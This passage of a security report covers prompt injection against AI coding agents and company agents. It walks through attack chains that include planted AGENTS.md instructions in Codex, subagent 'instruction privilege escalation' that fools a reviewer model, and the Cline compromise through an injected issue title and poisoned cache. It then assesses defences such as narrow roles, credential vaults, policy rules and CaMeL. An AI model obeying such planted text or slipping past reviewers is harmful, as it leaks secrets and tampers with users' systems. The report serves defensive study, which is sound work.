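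OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, in two stages that shared a folder. The first stage classified an issue. Ordinary code checked the classification before the second stage, which held a GitHub token, applied a label. An attacker could make the first stage write a file called AGENTS.md, which Codex loads as instructions when it starts. The second stage would then follow the attacker's instructions, even though the classification had passed the check. According to the notes, the first stage had no tools, but it must have had some way to write the file.

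Witts (2026) states in the subheading of *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged stole secrets from all three vendors' repositories, but the body of the article describes only planted instructions for Codex. Witts also says that the vendors have patched every flaw. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, adds that OpenAI separated the stages in its own workflow and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Customers who built similar workflows may have to make the same change themselves.

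### Another way into Claude Code Action

RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, had found other flaws in the same Anthropic software (*Poisoning Claude Code*, 2026). By default, only people who could change a repository were supposed to trigger the agent, but the check also let through every GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create. Anthropic fixed this four days after RyotaK reported it in January.

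Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues had a different problem. It deliberately let any GitHub user start the agent. The documentation called this setting risky, but many projects copied it with the rest of the example, as developers also did with AWS's default roles.

The secrets the agent could access included those needed to request a short-lived identity token from GitHub. An attacker could exchange that token for permission to change the repository's code. Stealing short-lived credentials can still do lasting harm, because malicious code added within the hour remains after the token expires. Cloud providers can also accept these identity tokens, so if a cloud role trusts the workflow, an attacker could presumably obtain that role's credentials in a similar way.

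RyotaK advises against letting outsiders trigger the agent, even with limited permissions. By June, RyotaK had reported around 50 flaws that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. That number supports Meged's view that the individual patches did not solve the problem.

### Text that gains a user's standing

In OpenAI's workflow, a stranger's text became instructions because of where the software put it. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) calls this kind of change "instruction privilege escalation."

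They sort the text a model receives into three levels. Tool output has the least authority, the user's messages have more, and system instructions, which usually come from the developer, have the most. Let $P(c)$ be the level at which a piece of text $c$ first reaches a model, and $P_k(c)$ its level after the harness has carried it into $k$ further inputs. Escalation has occurred when

$$P_k(c)>P(c).$$

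The main attack works as follows:

1. A developer asks a coding agent to set up a small application from a repository that the attacker controls.
2. The agent reads the repository's files, which arrive as tool output. They encourage it to hand the setup steps to a subagent, a second agent that does part of the work.
3. The agent passes on a step that runs the attacker's script.
4. The harness starts the subagent and gives it this step as a user's message.
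5. The subagent runs the script.

In one example, Codex with GPT-5.5 inspected a program that would let outsiders run commands on the computer, and refused a request to start it. When a subagent received the same request as a user's message, it started the program.

Some harnesses have a second model that reviews each action before it runs. In the same example, the reviewer rated the action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had approved nothing, but the reviewer had to infer what the user wanted from a conversation that labeled the attacker's text as the user's.

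He and colleagues tested six harnesses, each with a different model, against 13 objectives. Four involved stealing data or passwords, three involved tampering, four involved destruction or disruption, and two gave the attacker remote control. The harmful code was readable Python, so the models had a fair chance to recognise it. For comparison, the researchers tried three known injection methods that left the text at the tool level. Each attack had up to ten attempts per objective.

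The known methods mostly failed. With escalation, the attacks reached all 13 objectives on every harness, with and without a reviewer. The last two columns give the share of individual attempts that succeeded:

| Harness and model | Objectives reached by the best known method | Escalation, no reviewer | Escalation, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
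| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | No reviewer available |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | No reviewer available |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | No reviewer available |

Claude Code's higher rate with a reviewer is probably due to chance, since each rate is based on 13 successes in roughly 40 attempts. Qwen Code's reviewer did stop the one known attack that had succeeded against that agent without a reviewer, so reviewers are useful as long as the labels are right.

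One known method, imitating the model's own reasoning, had worked well in tests by Ye and colleagues. Here it achieved four objectives on Gemini CLI and none elsewhere. Newer models thus seem to resist this method, but they did not resist an attack that changes the label itself.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the label. A subagent starts a new conversation and may never see the suspicious file that the first agent read, so it also has less reason for doubt. Further tests used persistent goals and scheduled tasks. The harness sends a persistent goal back to the same agent as a user's message. These tests also reached all 13 objectives, which suggests that missing context is not the whole explanation.

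### From the user level to the system level

In a second attack, He and colleagues used a script to install a custom subagent with the attacker's text in its settings. The harness then loaded those settings as system instructions in later sessions. When the instructions stated the harmful purpose openly and no reviewer was active, Claude Code reached none of the 13 objectives and OpenCode reached all of them. When the researchers moved the harmful part into a separate script, every harness reached all 13.

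With a reviewer active, the installation succeeded in 46.2% of trials on Claude Code, and the later attack succeeded in 76.5% of attempts. If the two stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time. Like the planted memories in AgentCorruption, the subagent remains after the installation session ends.

The escalated text gives the attacker no new permissions on the computer or in the cloud, even though the paper's title uses the word "root", which on Linux means the account with unrestricted access. If the agent's role could not delete a database before, it still cannot. The blast radius $B$ stays the same, but the attacker has a better chance of using it. An attacker does gain new permissions by assuming another role.

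An attack can combine both kinds of escalation. One of the 13 objectives was to steal a service's key from the computer. If that key belongs to a cloud identity, stealing it also gives the attacker that identity's permissions.

### The Cline compromise

Criminals and other outsiders have begun to use such weaknesses. The best-documented case concerns Cline, an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, someone published an altered version of its command-line program on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's own account. Adnan Khan, who had found the underlying flaw, describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). Bargury used an AI tool to help reconstruct the attacker's actions from public GitHub records in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

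Cline had set up an agent based on Claude to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt, so the agent received a stranger's text as part of the developer's request rather than as lower-priority tool output.

The agent could not change Cline's code, and its workflow did not hold the publishing tokens. But that workflow shared a cache, a set of files stored to speed up later jobs, with the workflow that published a new test version every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache. The nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. A blast radius calculation therefore has to include any job that later runs files the agent can write.

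| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent | Rizwan |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no reply | Khan |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an injection in its title | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly jobs fail in a way that suggests a tampered cache | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes | Rizwan |
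| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold valid credentials | Khan |
| 11 February | Cline says that it has replaced all publishing credentials | Khan |
| 17 February | Someone publishes the altered package | Rizwan |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. The token still worked two weeks after the last suspicious failure, so $D$ in the formula above had not yet arrived. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. Cline has since stopped using long-lived tokens to publish on npm.

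Khan tested the injection in a copy of the repository. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, followed it every time, though he does not say how many tests he ran. In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack on the same model had rarely succeeded. Khan's injection probably worked more often partly because it asked for a helper package before the agent continued its work, as developers often do. Its place in the prompt probably helped too.

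### How sure the Cline evidence is

Cline confirms that the flaw existed and that someone used the exposed token, but the evidence linking the two is circumstantial. Rizwan presents the flaw as the explanation but cites no log in which Claude obeyed the planted title. Khan first wrote that it was unclear how the attacker got in and called the agent "the most obvious path".

Bargury found the issue from 28 January in a public archive after it had been deleted. The issue's title closely resembled text that Khan had used in a public test repository, which explains how the attacker could use the method twelve days before Khan published it. Bargury attributes both the theft and the altered package to the account that opened the issue. Rizwan's post-mortem does not identify who published the package, so that part of Bargury's attribution remains unconfirmed.

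The altered package did little harm. It added only a command that installed another agent, OpenClaw. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter who wanted to demonstrate the flaw, partly because the same account had probed another company's repository the day before.

The package was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower than the headline's figure, because one machine can download a package more than once. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026), so at least some of the downloads led to installations.

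The stolen token could publish packages but gave no access to a cloud account. However, the added command ran on developers' computers, so a command that copied AWS keys from them could have exposed many cloud accounts.

RyotaK writes that attackers had exploited variants of the flaws in Anthropic's example workflow before June, but gives only Cline as an example. Mitiga's coding test gives more direct evidence of cloud key theft, though it relies solely on Mitiga's own account. Mitiga says the theft gave the attacker lasting access to production systems, but its timeline ends when the agent sends the key out and does not show whether anyone used the key.

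## Which controls stop the attack

Even the most resistant current models follow some injections, and the guardrails that Shah tested missed almost every command planted in a log. A company therefore needs controls that still work after the model follows an injection. Most of these controls are older than language models, and agents mainly change where a company has to put them.

### One narrow role per agent

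In September 2026, AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, published guidance on protecting agents. AWS's *Agentic security* summarises it and recommends giving every agent its own identity, with temporary credentials that cover only its task. In AgentCorruption, this would have stopped the attack right after the attacker stole the credentials, because the public agent's role would not have given access to other agents' conversations, source code or keys.

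The owner of an internal agent can also restrict who may call it. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes policies that customers attach to the agent. In the example with three agents, Payroll's developer could use such a policy to refuse calls from Helpdesk, whatever permissions another team had given Helpdesk's role. The policy would have to deny those calls explicitly, because within one AWS account a permission in the caller's role is normally enough to allow the call.

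A narrow role still has to include the permissions that the agent needs for its job. A repair agent must be able to restart services, so an attacker who controls it can restart them during the busiest hour of the year. Narrow agent roles also do little to protect a coding agent that runs under a developer's own login.

### Permissions that travel with the user

A company assistant serves employees with different access rights. If its role covers everything that any of them may see, only the assistant's own code keeps one employee from reading another's data, and an injection can bypass that code.

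AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, published in August 2026, moves this check into the database. In its example, Sales and Finance employees share one agent. Their records are in one DynamoDB table (DynamoDB is an AWS database service), with a separate partition for each department.

1. An employee logs in and receives a signed token that states their department.
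2. The chat application sends the token to the agent along with the question.
3. The agent passes the token to AWS's Security Token Service, which checks the signature, the expiry date and whether the login service issued the token for this application.
4. The service returns credentials that last 15 minutes and carry the department as a label.
5. The agent queries the table with these credentials, and AWS rejects any request for another department's partition.

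The agent's own role has no access to the table, and the agent can't change the department because that would invalidate the token's signature. AWS concludes that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries", which is true for the DynamoDB table. If a planted instruction makes a Sales employee's agent ask for Finance's invoices, AWS denies the request. The example policy also allows only reading, so the agent can't delete records either.

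But the boundary only separates departments. Suppose a salesperson asks about a contract in which the customer has planted an instruction. The agent can read every Sales contract, and if it can also send data out, the instruction can make it send them all to the customer. In the Gemini calendar attack, Gemini likewise had exactly the permissions of the calendar's owner, and those were enough to leak private meetings.

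The harm also grows if several people's agents read the same planted text. Let $P(r)$ be the permissions of the shared role and $P(u)$ those of user $u$. An injection in one user's session can reach at most $P(r)\cap P(u)$. An injection in a shared document reaches

$$\bigcup_{u\in U}\big(P(r)\cap P(u)\big),$$

where $U$ is the set of users whose agents read the document. One reader from Sales and one from Finance are enough to expose both departments.

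Other parts of the design protect less than the table does. A policy can't restrict searches by department in Bedrock Knowledge Bases, AWS's document search for AI applications, so the agent's code adds a department filter. An attacker with the agent's credentials could leave the filter out. AWS acknowledges this and suggests separate knowledge bases for customers who need stricter isolation. The agent's code also holds the employee's token and the 15-minute credentials. If a tool leaks them, as the web tool did in AgentCorruption, the attacker can get that department's records and exchange the token for new credentials until the token expires.

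For outside services such as Salesforce, AgentCore exchanges the employee's login for a token that Salesforce limits to what the employee may see. *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, from HKU SPACE, a college of the University of Hong Kong, warns that if one component has the wrong settings, security "degrades silently". As with a role that is too broad, everything still works, so nobody looks for the mistake.

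The design also needs a logged-in user whose permissions the agent can use. When an alert starts a repair agent at night, there is no such user, so the company still has to write a narrow role for the agent.

### Keys the agent never holds

A credential vault stores a company's keys and adds them to an agent's requests after the requests leave the agent's sandbox. The agent names the service to call and never receives the key.

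Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested one such vault, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran code in its sandbox twice, with a single stored connection each time, first to FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and then to GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance.

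Some probes searched for the key in environment variables, in files and in the requests that the code prepared. Others requested credentials from the metadata services of AWS and Google. The researchers also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault attached the key to requests for the wrong address. They checked that a request to GitHub succeeded, to rule out that the sandbox passed only because it had no network connection.

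All 16 probes, in seven areas, gave the expected result. GitHub accepted the request although the code had supplied no key. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a key, the three websites received none, and the metadata requests timed out. The FRED connection failed because the vault sent the key in a header and FRED reads it from the web address. The failure did not reveal the key, so Kenney and colleagues report it separately as a configuration error.

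All five researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault. Their 16 probes are only a basic check. The researchers did not test redirects, which could make a vault send a key to the wrong site, and they did not run a prompt injection benchmark.

A vault would have stopped the attack in Mitiga's coding test when the agent went to open the file with the AWS keys, because the file would not have been there. In AgentCorruption, a signing gateway like the one in Strands Box would have kept the credentials off the researchers' computer. The attacker could then have acted only through the agent, and only while it kept following the attacker's instructions.

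Hiding a key doesn't stop an attacker from using the tool that works with it. If the GitHub connection may publish files, an injected agent can ask the vault to publish a private one. The vault adds the key, as it would for any other request, and GitHub accepts it. Kenney and colleagues' own ratings reflect this. They multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
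|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a key into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| An attacker reuses a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

These numbers are the researchers' judgements, and the 12 for prompt injection is the least certain because they did not measure it. The order is still plausible, because the vault helps most when the attacker wants the key itself and least when the attacker wants the access it gives.

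A vault also collects a company's keys in one place. The SANS Institute says an attack on LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many AI models, succeeded because LiteLLM kept long-lived credentials together with broad access. A vault's protection also depends on whether it uses a key on the agent's behalf or gives the agent the key. AWS offers agents a token vault and a connection to Secrets Manager, but the default role in AgentCorruption could fetch keys from Secrets Manager, so storing them there did not protect them.

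### Rules on each tool call

A company can also put a rule engine between the model and its tools. Under default deny, the engine refuses every call that no rule explicitly permits. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that guidance from AWS and SANS calls this the most critical design pattern for securing agents. The guidance names Cedar, a policy language AWS created, and Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine, as ways to write such rules.

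According to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a Cedar rule permits or forbids an action based on who requests it, what it affects and the circumstances. One matching prohibition outweighs any number of permissions, so a request $q$ goes through only if

$$\big(\exists\, p\in \text{Permit}: p \text{ matches } q\big)\ \wedge\ \big(\nexists\, f\in \text{Forbid}: f \text{ matches } q\big).$$

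A company might let the repair agent in Straiker's coffee shop restart the shop's existing containers but forbid any container that can control its host. The false health alert could still deceive the model, but the engine would refuse the attacker's manifest. The same rules would stop a forged tool request like those in CoreBreak if the harness sends every request through the engine. In a paper for companies, OpenAI similarly advises that untrusted text must not be able to authorise a consequential action by itself.

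Rules can restrict a narrow tool more precisely than a general one. A tool that restarts a named service is easy to restrict, but a rule for a tool that runs any shell command has to account for every dangerous command. Rules that check one call at a time can also miss a leak spread over two permitted steps, as in Meged's second round against Claude Code Action.

The engine also needs trustworthy information. On AgentCore, a customer's own program can add details such as the user's department before Cedar checks the request. The model can't change the department if the program reads it from the signed token, but an attacker who controls the model can choose it if the program reads it from the text of the tool call.

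Finally, the rules apply only to requests that pass through the engine. Zenity's researchers used the stolen credentials to send requests straight to AWS, where a rule on tool calls would not have applied. Tool rules therefore work best alongside a vault, which keeps the credentials from being stolen, or a narrow role, which limits what stolen credentials can do.

### Human approval

Some actions are necessary but too dangerous to run unattended. Under the AWS and SANS guidance, a person reviews every high-impact action, however confident the agent is, while low-impact actions run without review if the agent's confidence is high. Ignoring confidence for high-impact actions makes sense because a false diagnosis in a log can make the agent confidently wrong.

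Human approval could have stopped Straiker's attack before the agent started the attacker's container. In Mitiga's case, the programmer had turned approval off, and the malicious code in Amazon Q's extension would have turned it off automatically. The approval setting must therefore be stored where neither the agent nor another program on the same computer can change it.

People become unreliable approvers when they have too many actions to review. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people let unsafe actions through. If an agent makes 400 tool calls a day and each takes 30 seconds to check properly, checking them all would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the reviewer would soon start approving calls without checking them. If fixed rules handle 390 of the calls, checking the other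 ten takes five minutes.

A reviewer should also see the exact command and the text that prompted it, as well as the agent's explanation. An agent can make a false diagnosis sound convincing, and a file can contain more than its name suggests, as in the attack on Claude Desktop. Even seeing all of this may not help a reviewer who lacks the expertise to judge the command.

### Leaks that the answer doesn't show

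Some companies check an agent's answers for confidential data. *Silent Egress*, a February 2026 study by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, shows how much these checks can miss.

One experiment used an agent built on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, to summarise web pages. The harness fetched each page and put its title, description and text into the model's input, which also contained a secret key. The attack page contained an instruction to send the key to a certain address, supposedly to check the connection, and a server at that address recorded what arrived.

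The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the data left only through the agent's web requests, and the answer looked harmless. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

The 88.1% is weak evidence about current agents, because the model was small, the key was in plain view and the agent had only minimal instructions. The 95% probably applies better to them, because an agent's answer and its tool calls are separate outputs. A model can obey an instruction to send data without mentioning it in its answer, and Mitiga's attacker explicitly told the agent not to mention it.

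Lan and colleagues also had the agent send the key in four pieces, which can get past a filter that looks for whole keys. This made the attack less reliable. Averaged over the configurations, the agent contacted the server in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when it sent the key whole. The study's more detailed figures on split keys need caution because the reported chance of a leak within the first three requests is lower than the chance of a leak in the first one, which is impossible under the study's own definition.

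The researchers then tested defences, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the server | Request got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the developer's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
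| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The list of approved domains gives the clearest result. The model obeyed the attacker every time, but the network always stopped it. The three filters are harder to judge. The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any address containing "collect", a word that appears in the researchers' own sample attack. The last two inspect a request after the model has produced it, so they should not affect how often the model attempts the attack. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values, but don't explain how it would have known about the filter.

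A strict list of approved destinations would have blocked the upload in Mitiga's case and kept AgentCorruption's planted memories from reaching the attacker's web address. It would not have stopped the upload from Claude.ai, which went to an approved host. A list of web domains also doesn't cover DNS lookups, which the company would have to restrict separately.

Customers can also restrict traffic in the other direction, with an AWS policy that rejects a role's requests when they come from outside the company's network. Such a policy would have made the credentials in AgentCorruption useless on the researchers' computer, but none of these limits prevents destructive actions.

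### Spending caps and separate backups

A spending cap limits the damage from runaway loops and stolen computing time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a cap of $0.10 per session would have allowed normal sessions four times the spending they needed and cut the cost of the median attack by 86%. It would have limited the weekend bill for the chatbot in the earlier estimate, with ten attacked sessions an hour, to $60 instead of $2,040. The experiment included few normal sessions, so a company would need its own data to choose a cap.

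An attacker can still open many sessions, so the company also needs a cap on total spending. But an attacker who uses up that total shuts the agent down for everyone. Limits per user or network address make this harder. The provider's quotas act as a cap on machines, as long as the agent's role can't request higher quotas.

Backups need a similar separation. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. The storage must be outside the whole blast radius $B$, and so must any role that can change access to it. In the TicketReader example, the backups would have failed this test because the agent could reach them through two further roles.

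With such backups, the company would have had much less reason to meet Straiker's ransom demand, and a working version of the Amazon Q prompt would have done less damage. The company would still lose any changes made since the last backup and the time it takes to restore. Backups also don't undo a leak, and a backup made after an attack on an agent's memory contains the planted entries.

### Separating instructions from data

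The controls so far accept that an attacker may take over the agent's decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe designs that restrict which decisions untrusted text can affect. Their principle is that once an agent has read such text, the text must not be able to trigger any action that could cause harm. They propose six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
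|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results can do nothing |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Change what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
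| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

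CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines several of these ideas. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise this week's support tickets and email the summary to their manager.

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the tickets, has them summarised and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the tickets.
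3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, summarises them.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the company's rules, one of which might be that an email address must not come from a ticket.
5. If the rules allow it, the interpreter sends the email.

A planted ticket can distort the summary, but it can't make the agent delete a database, because the program contains no delete step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents, while task performance stayed comparable.

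*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) examined three agents working together, each with its own CaMeL protection. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider.

The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program. The attacks on subagents by He and colleagues exploited the same change from data to user request. The leak also complicates the advice to avoid the lethal trifecta by dividing private data, untrusted content and outside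 communication among several agents, because it happened even though different agents read the data and sent it out.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents two parts. One contains instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads. The other contains data, which that model never sees. The interpreter refuses to put anything from a tool into the first part. They tested 949 attacks per model and setting, and these are the shares that succeeded:

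| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for most of the average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show what CaMeL adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

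CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On a second benchmark, with 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment and no attacks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data and could not add a step when the data showed that one was needed.

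Agents that read logs would probably be hampered most, because each finding determines what they check next. A developer could program responses to likely faults in advance, such as restarting a service when the log shows that it has crashed. A false log entry could then trigger an unnecessary restart, but the attacker could not use it to introduce their own repair, the step that made Straiker's attack so damaging.

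Multi-CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of where a value came from when untrusted data determines which part of the program runs. Its tests covered only hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from a single superior. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so a company that wants such guarantees has to give its agent a narrower job.

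### Detection and containment

A hijacked agent's requests look like its ordinary work in AWS's activity log, because they come from its normal role and AWS allows them. A broad role makes the attack even harder to spot, because AWS denies the agent almost nothing. With narrow roles and default deny, a hijacked agent is more likely to attempt something forbidden, and each refusal gives the company a sign that something is wrong.

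A company that wants to see more has to record the model's inputs as well as its outputs. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes a system from Uber that collects agents' prompts, reasoning and tool calls and searches them for signs of injection or data theft. Elastic advises customers who get an alert from its AgentCore rule to check whether anyone used the agent's role outside AgentCore around the same time. Finding such use would connect a suspicious prompt with stolen credentials, the two parts of AgentCorruption.

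The AWS and SANS guidance recommends recording at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning detection rules. Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents are already running during those 30 days. AWS also notes elsewhere that updates to models, prompts and tools change how agents behave, so the record goes out of date. A company that changes its agent every few weeks may never have a month of comparable data.

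Detection also has to be fast. In Mitiga's case, 82 seconds passed between the agent opening the AWS keys and sending them out. Elastic's rule for AgentCore runs every ten minutes. An 82-second theft that began at a random time would finish before the next run of a rule on that schedule about 86% of the time.

The guidance therefore recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person. Containment then covers four areas at once:

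- The company revokes the agent's credentials and suspends its sessions.
- It blocks outgoing traffic.
- It disables the agent's tools and freezes its state.
- It restricts access to data and records more detail.

Revoking credentials does not remove planted memories like those in AgentCorruption, but freezing the agent's state keeps it from acting on them and preserves the evidence. Neither step shuts down machines the attacker has already started, so someone has to look for those separately.

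False alarms limit how sensitive a circuit breaker can be. If a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and the breaker wrongly flags one call in a thousand, it suspends agents 100 times a day for no reason. An attacker could also trigger it on purpose, for example to disable a repair agent just before causing an outage. AWS therefore distinguishes behaviour that software should contain at once from behaviour that a person should judge first.

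The guidance also recommends keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, so investigators can reconstruct how the agent reached a decision. Kenney and colleagues advise removing login headers and other secrets from these records before storing them. Otherwise, a key that a user pasted into a chat stays in the log, where an attacker or another agent may find it.
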